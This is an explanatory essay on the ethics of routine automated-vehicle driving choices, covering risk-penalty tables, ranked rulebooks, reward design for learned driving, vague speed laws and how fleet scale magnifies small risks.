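# The ethics of everyday driving decisions: why exact specification and repetition at scale make them matter

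## Where the argument began

The ethics of everyday driving concerns how vehicles should behave in ordinary traffic, when no crash is imminent. It has developed mostly around automated vehicles, whose software does all the driving, at least within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. A typical case is a car nearing a crosswalk on a city street. A delivery van parked just short of the crossing hides part of the pavement, so the driver cannot see whether somebody is about to step out.

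The driver has to decide whether to slow down, how early to start, what speed to hold past the van, how much room to leave beside it, and when to conclude that nobody is coming. A car close behind may not expect any braking. School may be letting out nearby, or it may be midnight. Careful drivers handle this without much thought, and usually nothing happens. But no useful speed is entirely safe. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich pointed out that a car going faster than walking pace cannot stop for a child who runs out at the last second, and that walking pace is far too slow for people who need to get somewhere.

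Himmelreich calls situations like this one "mundane". They differ from the crash dilemmas that made the ethics of automated vehicles famous, which are often called trolley cases after a thought experiment about a runaway tram. In a typical crash dilemma, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, too close for the car to stop in time, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its own passenger. Himmelreich sets three conditions for such a dilemma. A collision is imminent and unavoidable, the vehicle has enough control to choose who is harmed, and the outcome of each choice is certain. The car nearing the van meets none of these conditions. There will probably be no collision, there may not even be a pedestrian, and the car is choosing how fast to drive rather than whom to harm.

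Writers define "automated vehicle" slightly differently. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades vehicles from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Vikram Bhargava and Brian Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, reserve the term for level 5, where the vehicle never requires human attention. Himmelreich also includes level 4. Both definitions exclude level 3 cars, which still need some human attention.

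In ordinary speech, "risk" can mean an unwanted event, its cause or its probability. Risk analysts mean the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people. The risk is one death, the same as for a 1% chance of killing 100 people. A car that passes the van faster raises both the probability and the severity of harm, since it is more likely to hit a pedestrian who steps out and will do more damage if it does.

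### From sensor readings to a path and a speed

Driving software typically works in stages. It turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a confidence level. It predicts where those objects will go over the next few seconds. Then it generates candidate paths, each with its own speeds, and scores them. It uses the highest-scoring path to control the steering, motor and brakes. It repeats this cycle many times a second.

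The ethics enters mainly at the scoring. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, wrote down a simple version of the sum that a vehicle might compute for each path:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X is the set of things that could happen if the vehicle takes the path, s(x) is the severity of one such outcome, and P(x | X) is its probability given that choice of path. The sum is the total risk of the path, and the vehicle picks the path with the lowest total. Setting the severities means putting death, injury and a dented door on one scale. Goodall considers the severities the hardest part morally and the probabilities among the hardest parts technically.

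The inputs are uncertain too. In an example from the 2016 paper, a vehicle deciding whether to change lanes estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. If the second figure assumes that the pedestrian is really there, the chance of somebody entering the road is 63%, against a 2% chance that another vehicle is in the blind spot. These odds seem to favor changing lanes, but the decision also depends on how bad each collision would be.

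A Google patent that Goodall discusses shows the same arithmetic in an entirely undramatic setting. An automated vehicle has stopped behind a large truck, which blocks its view of the traffic signal. Moving into the left lane would reveal whether the truck is waiting at a red light or has broken down. The patent lists what could go wrong with the move:

| Bad event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
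|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck hits the vehicle | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle hits it | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Vehicle in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| It hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| It loses the view from its camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| It loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move spoils a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

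Without a right turn ahead, the penalties add up to 8, so the move makes sense only if a view of the signal is worth more than 8. Goodall cautions that the numbers are illustrative and may not match any real vehicle's. Still, choosing such numbers involves a value judgment. Here, hitting a pedestrian counts as five times as bad as colliding with an oncoming vehicle, and an engineer who thought the ratio should be ten would build a car that changes lanes a little less often.

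Some driving software has no table like this. A neural network that learns from recordings of human drivers may produce a path without anyone assigning a severity to anything, but it will still slow the vehicle by some particular amount at a half-hidden crosswalk. Here, "setting" means any fixed feature of driving software, written or learned, that determines how the vehicle behaves in a type of situation.

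### From crash dilemmas to everyday driving

Early writing on the subject dealt mostly with crashes. In 2014 Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, knew of no published research on how highly automated vehicles should crash, and set out to show that the question was partly a moral one. In Goodall's main example, adapted from Gary Marcus, an oncoming bus veers into an automated vehicle's lane on a two-lane bridge. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past works only if the bus moves back, and otherwise the crash is worse than the head-on one. This is not a crash dilemma in Himmelreich's sense, because the outcomes are uncertain, and most of the cases that newspapers covered were simpler.

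The other popular subject was blame. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2015) considered who should be held responsible for a crash when nobody was driving. AI Futures' *Ethical Crashing and Safety Requirements of Autonomous Vehicles* criticizes the debate as "fairly one-sided", with nearly all of it devoted to these two questions.

The claim that everyday driving involves ethics appeared early, in replies to sceptics. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) answers nine criticisms of the field, including that people rarely make ethical decisions at the wheel. Goodall replies that drivers make them often, without noticing. Speeding is one such decision, and so is crossing the yellow line to give a cyclist more room, because anything that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous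 Driving* (2026), Patrick Lin made a similar argument in 2016, treating emergency braking, following distance and the passing of cyclists as moral choices about risk.

Goodall's 2016 paper made this reply its main argument, partly for tactical reasons. Crash dilemmas are easy to dismiss as unrealistic, and Goodall worried that critics would dismiss the ethics of automated vehicles along with them. Goodall therefore points to choices that every vehicle makes all the time: where to drive in the lane, how much room to give a pedestrian, whether that should depend on how the pedestrian looks or behaves, and what headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead) to keep. Each carries some risk of a crash. Goodall adds that once these choices are fixed in software, any imbalance in the risk will produce a corresponding increase in actual crashes.

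Meanwhile, official interest was fading in the United States. Goodall (2017) reports in *Risk Management* that the federal road safety agency's 2016 guidelines asked developers to consider ethics, but the 2017 version dropped the request.

Himmelreich came to the subject through engineers. In lab meetings at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, they kept returning to how a self-driving car should approach a crosswalk. Himmelreich, a philosopher, had expected to discuss whether the car should save its passengers or the pedestrians, and at first thought the crosswalk question was easy. In *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, an interview with Justice Everywhere from the same period, Himmelreich said that philosophers had often followed an agenda set by public discussion, and that trade-offs about risk and standards of safety were the bigger problem. Himmelreich's 2018 article, which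 made this case, builds openly on Goodall's work but adds an explanation of why everyday driving should become an ethical problem now, even though people have been driving past parked vans for a century.

The explanation has two parts, which Himmelreich calls the challenges of specificity and scale. The behaviour of an automated vehicle has to be specific, whereas human drivers can get by on intuition. One person's driving style also makes little difference overall, but a setting governs a whole fleet, meaning all the vehicles that run the same software. Himmelreich summarises the challenge of scale as "Algorithms become policy" in the magazine version, which appeared shortly after a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

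By 2025, engineers were making the same points in the introductions to technical papers. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) contrasts human drivers, who decide case by case, with automated vehicles, which must encode trade-offs that apply across all vehicles. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) warns that focusing on rare dilemmas can obscure decisions about following distance, busy intersections and yielding to pedestrians.

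### An older complaint, about human drivers

Some philosophers wanted an ethics of ordinary driving well before self-driving software became a concern. In 2004 Douglas Husak published "Vehicles and Crashes: Why is this Moral Issue Overlooked?", which opens by urging philosophers to think harder about "the many moral issues that arise from our frequent use" of cars. Four years later the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans looked for relevant work in the professional literature and found only Husak's paper. Evans's *Death in Traffic* (2008) contrasted this lack of work with the 1.2 million road deaths a year worldwide. Sober drivers killed about 90% of the child pedestrians who died on American roads. Small choices about speed also mattered a good deal. On city streets in Adelaide, every 5 km/h above the 60 km/h limit roughly doubled a driver's risk of a crash that put somebody in hospital.

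Bhargava and Berkey suggest how philosophers could overlook all this. Most philosophers took driving as a clear example of a risk that people may impose on each other. If a theory of risk implied that driving was wrong, they counted that against the theory rather than asking whether driving was wrong. Ori's *Why Not Road Ethics?* (2020) repeated the complaint of neglect sixteen years after Husak. *Why Egalitarian Philosophers (and the Rest of Us) Should Be More Concerned* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, made it again and criticized the tacit assumption that traffic is a technical matter best left to planners.

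Himmelreich's argument is independent of Husak's complaint and slightly at odds with it. Husak and Evans hold that the way people drive already deserves moral scrutiny. Himmelreich is willing to grant that a reasonably careful human driver need not dwell on how best to pass a crosswalk, but argues that automation changes this.

### The argument in premises

The 2018 article does not number its premises. Set out in order, with the steps that it leaves implicit filled in, the argument runs:

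1. In everyday driving situations, how a vehicle behaves affects the risk of injury and death, and also other things that people value, such as getting to places quickly.
2. Human drivers handle these situations by intuition, and as long as they drive reasonably, the way any one of them does so makes no significant difference overall.
3. An automated vehicle cannot rely on a driver's intuition, so its makers must settle exactly how it behaves, whether by writing rules or by training it (specificity).
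4. What they settle applies to every vehicle that runs the software, each time such a situation arises, so small differences in behaviour add up to large differences in harm and in other outcomes (scale).
5. A choice that somebody has to make for a great many vehicles, and that has large effects on people's safety and other interests, is an ethically important choice.
6. Therefore, the choice of how automated vehicles behave in everyday driving situations is ethically important.

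The conclusion leaves open how fast to pass the van. Himmelreich accepts that crash dilemmas have their uses and objects only to the central place they have held. The article goes on to sort the ethical issues into three kinds: making vehicles as safe as possible, balancing safety against other values, and correcting the incentives that the law creates.

Safety raises ethical questions as well as technical ones. One manufacturer may write rules for the half-hidden crosswalk while another lets its cars learn from human drivers, and some approaches will be safer than others. Each company may also get stuck with a solution that it cannot improve by small changes, even though a competitor has found a better one. Regulators could ban all but the safest vehicles, which would limit economic freedom somewhat. They could make companies share what they have learned, which would somewhat weaken intellectual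 property rights and perhaps users' privacy. Or they could leave the choice to buyers, who also care about things other than safety, and the roads would probably be more dangerous as a result.

Even a perfectly engineered car would face conflicts between safety and other values. Braking hard before every obscured crosswalk protects pedestrians but slows traffic. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, gives the example of left turns across oncoming traffic. A fleet could avoid them by driving around the block, which would make journeys safer but longer. How a car accelerates and brakes also affects its emissions, noise and wear. If automated vehicles reliably yielded to pedestrians, a city would have to decide whether pedestrians should have priority everywhere and whether it still needed crosswalks.

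In American tort law, the damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependents lose, so killing a high earner costs more. A manufacturer that wanted to keep its liability constant across districts would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

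## Specificity: why software needs exact answers where drivers use judgment

Himmelreich illustrates the challenge of specificity with the instruction "slow down," which most people would give if asked how a car should approach a half-hidden crosswalk. Any driver can follow that instruction and decide the details, but an engineer cannot turn it into software because it doesn't specify a target speed, a braking force, or how likely a pedestrian must be before the car slows down.

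Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and "slow down" means reaching the crosswalk at 30. If it brakes very gently, at 1 m/s², it has to start about 62 metres away. At 4 m/s², which passengers would notice, it can wait until it is 15 metres away. Both ways of braking fit the instruction to slow down. The target speed matters too. A car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h, and 5 metres from 20 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 7 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h will hit them, but one travelling at 20 km/h will stop in time.

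Human drivers make these choices by feel. Himmelreich treats the difficulty of programming them as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines. Poszler (2024) notes in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* that companies have to program such choices in advance, including how much distance a car keeps from others. One of the essays in that dissertation lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition.

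Much of traffic law relies on drivers' judgment, so it gives engineers little help. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 21703* (2024) requires drivers to keep a "reasonable and prudent" gap to the vehicle ahead, allowing for speed, traffic and road conditions. The Iowa Code's *Following too closely* (2013) has almost the same wording, which goes back to 1939. Neither gives a distance, but a car's software has to keep one, so somebody has to specify it.

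### Putting a price on everything

One way to get an exact answer is to give every bad event a numerical penalty. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent that does this for a car stuck behind a truck. In the table, a collision from behind is a tenth as severe as hitting a pedestrian but thirty times as likely, so the less severe accident counts three times as much in the decision, with a penalty of 3 against 1. The penalties for moving into the left lane total 8, or 58 if the move spoils a planned right turn.

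The patent also includes a calculation of the move's value. Knowing the state of the traffic signal is worth 100. The car has a 60% chance of reading the signal correctly from behind the truck and a 90% chance from the left lane, so moving gains 30. Subtracting the penalty of 8 for moving leaves 22. The car moves because this is above the example's threshold of 10. With a right turn ahead, the result is −28, and the car stays in its lane.

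Now let v be the value of knowing the signal and p the penalty for the chance of hitting a pedestrian. Without a right turn, the car changes lanes if

$$0.3v - (7 + p) > 10$$

With v at 100, the car stays put only if a designer raises the penalty p from 1 to 13, making hitting a pedestrian thirteen times as bad. Lowering v from 100 to 60 has the same effect. So in this example the number with the most obvious moral meaning matters much less than one that looks purely technical, and an ethics review that checked only the severities of crashes would miss v.

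The table also implies some strange trade-offs. A spoiled right turn carries a penalty of 50, the same as a 0.05% chance of hitting a pedestrian. If the car followed the table literally, it would accept a risk of almost 1 in 2,000 of hitting somebody to keep its right turn. The figures are only illustrative, and no company would defend this trade-off. But every table of this kind implies a trade-off between each pair of entries, whether or not anyone thought about it, and an engineer can calculate it before the car is driven.

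Goodall sees this openness as the method's main advantage. After a crash, investigators could trace the calculation and change a number that had made the car drive badly. Goodall describes two ways to choose the severities. Engineers can write in explicit preferences, such as giving every human life the same value, or they can adjust the numbers until the car drives in a way that seems reasonable. The second approach makes the numbers hard to interpret, because a severity of 100,000 might reflect a view about pedestrians or might just be the figure that stopped the car from hesitating at junctions.

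### Ranking the rules

Engineers can also rank what matters instead of giving it a numerical weight. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule is a function that scores a possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance.

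Even a speed limit can be written as several different rules. Censi and colleagues use a limit of 45 km/h as an example. The crudest rule scores 0 if the car stays below the limit throughout and 1 if it does not, so once a car has broken the limit, speeding more does not change its score. A better rule counts the time spent above the limit, and a third multiplies that time by the highest excess speed. The last two are both reasonable readings of the limit, but they can rank the same choices differently. Suppose a car can either do 50 km/h for five seconds or 60 km/h for two. Under the second rule the scores are 5 and 2, so the short burst is better. Under the third they are 25 and 30, so the short burst is worse.

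When the rules have a complete ranking, the software compares outcomes much as a dictionary orders words. It looks at the top rule first and consults a lower one only to break a tie. Now take a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid double yellow line, which drivers may not cross. The opposite lane is empty. The car can stay behind, squeeze past within its own lane, or cross the line and leave plenty of room. Each option breaks exactly one of three rules:

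| Manoeuvre | Leave the cyclist room | Do not cross the line | Make progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | kept | kept | broken |
| Squeeze past in the lane | broken | kept | kept |
| Cross the line to pass | kept | broken | kept |

Three rules can be ranked in six ways, and each manoeuvre results from two of those rankings, because the car breaks whichever rule ranks last. If progress ranks last, the car stays behind the cyclist until the road changes. If keeping to the lane ranks last, it crosses the line. If clearance ranks last, it passes the cyclist too closely. Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice in a planning experiment, with a stationary vehicle in place of the cyclist. When keeping to the lane ranked above clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. When the two rules were swapped, the path crossed the lane boundary.

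For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues put the cyclist case to 18 experts on automated vehicles, twelve from universities and six from industry. The researchers first asked open questions about what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, obeying the law, efficiency, comfort, fairness, emissions and local custom. The experts then watched a video in which an automated vehicle carrying a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed.

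Only one of the experts, the specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said that the vehicle should stay behind the bicycle. Several thought it should overtake despite the line, because a car driving slowly behind a bicycle holds up traffic, frustrates its passengers and makes the cyclist nervous. One expert expected the car to stay behind because overtaking is risky, while another wanted it to overtake because obstructing traffic is also risky.

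Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. Where strict obedience to the law would interfere with comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the vehicle should do the practical thing, provided that safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, with limited departures when a rule conflicts with something more important. Under these guidelines, respecting the line ranks last among the considerations in the table.

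The interviews support that ranking less strongly than they may seem to. Interviewers asked the experts what would happen next in the video, not what should happen, so the views on what the car should do came only from experts who volunteered them. Some experts also assumed that an impatient human would take the wheel and overtake, which doesn't solve the problem for a vehicle with no driver. The proviso that safety be "fully maintained" is also hard to apply, because pulling into the opposite lane always adds some risk and the guidelines give no figure for how far ahead the road must be clear.

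Strict priorities have a related problem. Goodall discusses a proposed vehicle that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. It might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another car, even when braking would mean only a mild, low-speed collision. Rulebooks partly avoid this because their rules can score how bad a crash is, for example by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. But strict priorities can still cause problems in everyday driving. A parked car is always a little safer than a moving one, so if the top rule counted every small reduction in the chance of injury, the car would never set off. One of Suryana's experts similarly remarked that insisting on zero risk could mean not moving at all.

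The usual solution is a threshold. Censi and colleagues' clearance rule is satisfied once the car is a set distance from the obstacle, and the lower rules have influence only after that. Somebody has to choose that distance, or a procedure has to learn it from data. Ranked rules can also still need weights. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave equal rank to a rule against changing lanes too near an intersection and a rule against sharp turns. They added the two scores, using a constant to set the importance of the second, and the car's path changed with the constant. Ranking the rules reduces the number of trade-offs that engineers have to quantify, but some remain.

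The approach worked on real cars. In 2019 nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200.

### Driving that nobody wrote down

A neural network doesn't need to be given numerical weights or a ranking of priorities. Engineers can train it to imitate recordings of human drivers, or let it practise in simulation and reward it for driving well. It will then slow down for the half-hidden crosswalk without anyone having chosen 30 km/h. If software can learn to judge traffic as people do, perhaps nobody has to supply exact answers.

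Himmelreich anticipated this reply and gave two answers. Recordings of human driving carry human biases, such as in whom drivers yield to. Pedestrians may also behave differently around automated vehicles, so a car that copies human drivers may learn responses that don't suit the pedestrians it meets. These are good reasons to be wary of imitation, but they don't show that the makers of a learned system have to specify anything exactly.

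When a network learns to drive by imitating people, choices about the data and the training objective determine its speed, even though nobody types one in. Suppose that half the recorded drivers passed the van at 20 km/h and half at 40. A network trained to minimise its squared error will drive at 30, a speed that none of them chose. A network trained to reproduce the whole spread will sometimes drive at 20 and sometimes at 40. If the engineers want it to copy only the careful drivers, they have to decide who counts as careful.

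In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error. A reward function gives the result of each action an explicit numerical score, and training pushes the software towards whatever scores highest. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 research papers on driving, ten of them in detail. They first compared a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the second outcome. Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for nine of the ten papers, and seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. This can easily happen when the points for progress before the crash outweigh the penalty for crashing.

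A subtler test asks how much crashing a reward function will put up with before it scores driving no better than staying parked. Call the total score of a journey G and the probability of arriving safely p. The two options are equally good when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

Suppose a reward function gives 0 for staying parked, 100 for arriving safely and −900 for crashing halfway. Driving and parking have the same expected score when p, the probability of arriving safely, is 0.9, or nine safe journeys for every crash. If each journey is 10 km long, the nine journeys and the half-finished one add up to 95 km. The function therefore gives driving a higher expected score than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 95 km. To raise the standard to one crash in a million kilometres, the penalty for crashing would have to be about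 10 million.

Even under the strictest of the nine published functions, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would still have been rated acceptable. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues.

These figures describe how much safety the reward functions would trade for progress. They do not predict how often the trained cars would crash, because a car still scores better by avoiding a crash when doing so loses it few points elsewhere. The functions came from research papers, one of them about a racing video game, so the figures are not direct evidence about cars on the road. Small penalties also have a practical use early in training, when a car that loses millions of points for each crash may learn that the best policy is to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper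 level as the driving improves.

Still, the researchers had set a penalty for crashing, apparently without working out what it implied. Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had made a first version, watched how the software drove, and adjusted the weights or changed what the function measured until they liked the result. This is Goodall's second way of choosing severities. Knox and colleagues worry that a function tuned in one setting may have unknown effects in others.

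Many of the functions also rewarded habits instead of results. In at least 13 of the 19 papers, cars earned points for things like staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles or not changing lanes. These habits are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Designers also make a choice when they leave something out. If the reward function ignores passengers' comfort, it doesn't discourage harsh braking unless the braking affects something else it scores.

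*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found similar weaknesses three years later. According to the review, researchers still pay too little attention to designing the reward, and have trouble combining conflicting goals and allowing for differences in region, weather and type of road. The review adds that the same limitations affect the objective functions in conventional driving software, which engineers build from separate modules.

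### A better version of the premise

Himmelreich's 2018 argument rests on the claim that people can decide intuitively and machines cannot. That claim is much less convincing now, because a network that slows for a crosswalk without using a stated rule is doing something close enough to intuition for the purposes of the argument. The claim was already a little awkward in 2018, since Himmelreich likens learned behaviour to intuitive, unconscious decision-making in the same article.

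However, the argument works without it. The third premise can instead be that developers fix how an automated vehicle will behave before it meets a situation, and that they can test this behaviour in advance and change it if they do not like the results. Developers have this control whether the software contains a table of penalties or millions of learned weights.

Software's behaviour can be fixed without being the same every time. A network that passes a van at 20 km/h on some days and 40 on others has a fixed pattern of behaviour, even if nobody can predict which speed it will choose on a given day. When an update changes that pattern, the developers have fixed a new one.

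Software differs from people most in how it can be tested. Engineers can run the same car past the same simulated van thousands of times, move the child by half a metre, change the light, and record the speed each time. They can find out that the car takes the crosswalk at 34 km/h even if nobody chose that speed. But they cannot test every street, and a learned system may behave oddly in a case nobody tried.

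Adjusting a learned system is harder. Goodall contrasts risk calculations, whose numbers anyone with access can change, with the black box of machine learning. An engineer cannot simply find and turn down the weight that makes a network too fast at crosswalks. Retraining with different data or rewards may fix the speed at crosswalks but make other behaviour worse. But developers can put a hand-written limit on top of the learned behaviour. In Rulebooks, for example, the clearance around an obstacle can come from data on local driving, while the safety rules above it apply whatever the data contain.

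Human driving is to some extent fixed in advance too. A commuter who has passed the same crosswalk for ten years probably takes it at much the same speed each morning, a habit that driving instructors and speed limits helped to form. The difference from software is partly one of degree, but a car company can measure its car's behaviour in a thousand versions of the scene and has a fair chance of changing the car's speed by 4 km/h. No outsider can measure the commuter's behaviour that way, and nobody can reliably change the commuter's speed by that amount. Once the company's engineers know that the car passes the crosswalk at 34 km/h, leaving it at that speed is a decision. If they never checked, they are still responsible for putting the car on the road without checking.

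The new premise gives up Himmelreich's claim that engineers would struggle with specificity, since a company that trains a good network may hardly notice any difficulty. But the company has still answered the question of how fast to pass the van, and someone can ask it to defend that answer.

### Is vagueness useful?

Perhaps it is a mistake to want exact answers at all, because vague norms have advantages on the road. No legislature can list every combination of fog, brakes, children and delivery vans, and any single speed limit will be too fast in some conditions and far too slow in others. A phrase like "reasonable and prudent" leaves the decision to the driver, who can see the road. Such wording also seems to last, since the same words in the Iowa statute covered the cars of 1939 and those of 2013.

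Montana's daytime speed law once required people to drive at a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper" for the conditions (Montana Code Annotated, *Speed restrictions*, 1997). It listed factors to consider, such as traffic, brakes, the width of the road and the view ahead, but gave no limit in miles per hour.

The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) ended that. In March 1996, a highway patrol officer had followed Stanko's nearly new sports car for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph. The road was dry and almost empty, but also narrow and hilly. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's Attorney General could not name one in court either, saying "I cannot give you a number". When a judge asked what speed would certainly be legal on a clear day with a sound car and light traffic,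 the Attorney General replied that it depended.

The court struck down the speed rule as too vague to support a criminal charge. The law listed the relevant factors but did not specify how to weigh them, so drivers could not know when they were breaking it, and about 190 patrol officers could each apply their own idea of how fast was too fast. The vote was 4–3, as Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998) reported, and the Attorney General announced plans to ask for a 75 mph limit on the interstates. In *State v. Stanko*, Regnier dissented from the finding that the rule was void on its face. The majority left the laws against reckless and careless driving in place, though these also depend on judgment.

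The ruling concerned what a state may punish people for, so it does not show that vague driving norms are bad in general. But the Montana Supreme Court also observed that working out a reasonable speed on Stanko's road would require calculating sight distances and stopping distances, which an average driver is not qualified to do. An automated vehicle can do these calculations many times a second, so one of the best excuses for giving people a vague rule, that they could not follow a precise one, does not apply to it.

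An exact setting can still be flexible. It can be a formula that takes in fog, road surface, the time of day and the car behind, and returns a different, definite speed for each combination. A car that uses such a formula adapts to circumstances, as the "reasonable and prudent" standard requires.

Censi and colleagues make the best case for leaving some rules unranked, under the maxim "good specifications specify little". A rulebook can put safety on top without ranking clearance against lane-keeping, which leaves each manufacturer some freedom. But they also describe how, in practice, developers settle the priorities the rulebook left open until the ranking is complete, because the car cannot take two paths at once.

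A human driver chooses how fast to pass a van while at the wheel, and a court may review the choice afterwards. For an automated vehicle, an engineer makes that choice months before the journey. A jury can still ask after a crash whether the speed was reasonable, but the engineer had to pick it without knowing what the jury would say.

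## Scale: how one setting becomes a policy for a whole fleet

The engineer's choice also applies to every other car that runs the same software. Himmelreich's phrase "Algorithms become policy" covers three separate claims about this: small effects add up over many journeys, one company controls how a whole fleet behaves, and one car's mistake is likely to recur in the others because they behave alike. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, the effects of human driving habits add up although nobody controls them, and a company could control its fleet completely while giving the cars different settings in each city.

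### What a tiny risk adds up to

Suppose that a driving habit, such as following slightly too closely, causes one extra death every 10 billion miles. A driver who covers 810,000 miles in a lifetime then has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of ever killing someone through it:

$$\frac{810{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000081 \approx \frac{1}{12{,}000}$$

The lifetime mileage is a reasonable guess. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 lifetimes of driving, or a little under 880,000 miles per lifetime.

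Few people would change how they drive to avoid a 1 in 12,000 risk. But Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and if all of them had the habit, it would kill about 330 people a year. These would be statistical deaths, meaning that nobody could say in advance who would die. Even afterwards they would be hard to identify, because the habit would add less than 1% to the roughly 40,000 road deaths the United States has had each year this decade.

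No company's cars drive anywhere near 3.3 trillion miles. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Collins (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or some 200 million a year. If the larger fleet drove as far per car, the same habit would have these effects:

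| Who has the habit | Miles | Expected extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One driver, in a lifetime | 810,000 | 0.00008 |
| Waymo's fleet in 2026, in a year | 200 million | 0.02 |
| A fleet of 20,000, in a year | 1 billion | 0.1 |
| All American drivers, in a year | 3.3 trillion | 330 |

At its 2026 size, Waymo's fleet would cause one such death about every 50 years. So for very small risks of death, the argument from addition applies mostly to much larger fleets that do not exist yet.

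Less serious harms add up sooner. Waymo reports that its driverless cars have been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. A setting that raised this rate by 5% would cause one more injury crash every 30 million miles. The fleet covers that distance in less than two months, while a human driver would need about 37 lifetimes. The company would have about seven more injury crashes a year, or more than 30 if it had 20,000 cars.

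The best-measured example of a small change with a large total effect is speed. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson studied what happened to crashes when Sweden changed its speed limits, and proposed that fatal crashes vary with about the fourth power of the average speed of traffic:

$$\frac{F_2}{F_1} = \left(\frac{v_2}{v_1}\right)^4$$

Here F is the number of fatal crashes and v the average speed, before and after the change. If the average rises by 1%, fatal crashes rise by about 4%. In 2009 the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik reanalysed the evidence and put the exponent at about 4 for rural roads and freeways but about 2.6 for city streets, where the estimate was much less certain. A 2019 update by Elvik and colleagues again found a strong relationship. Hardly any passenger would notice if the average speed on a set of streets rose from 30 to 31 km/h, but by the urban estimate fatal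 crashes would increase by about 9%.

A large fleet can change that average in a way one driver cannot. If a fleet made up a tenth of the traffic and drove 5% slower than before, the average speed would fall by 0.5% and fatal crashes by about 2% on rural roads, or a little over 1% in town. This assumes that a formula based on human traffic still holds when only some cars slow down and those cars are automated. It may not, because a car that reacts faster than a person may gain less safety from slowing down, and impatient drivers may overtake it.

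Philosophers disagree about whether many tiny risks to different people add up morally as they do arithmetically. Scale also multiplies the risks from rare emergencies, so it is not by itself a reason to focus on everyday driving instead.

### Waymo's cars become more assertive

For years, Waymo's cars drove extremely cautiously in San Francisco. Bindley (2025) recalled in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that a Waymo reaching a stop sign at the same time as another car would let the other car go first. During 2025, people began to notice a change. A driver in a two-lane tunnel saw two Waymos ahead change lanes at the same moment, which the driver had never seen anyone do there. Another Waymo began accelerating as soon as a pedestrian in a crosswalk had passed its front. At a four-way stop, one set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting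 its turn. In San Bruno, police pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn.

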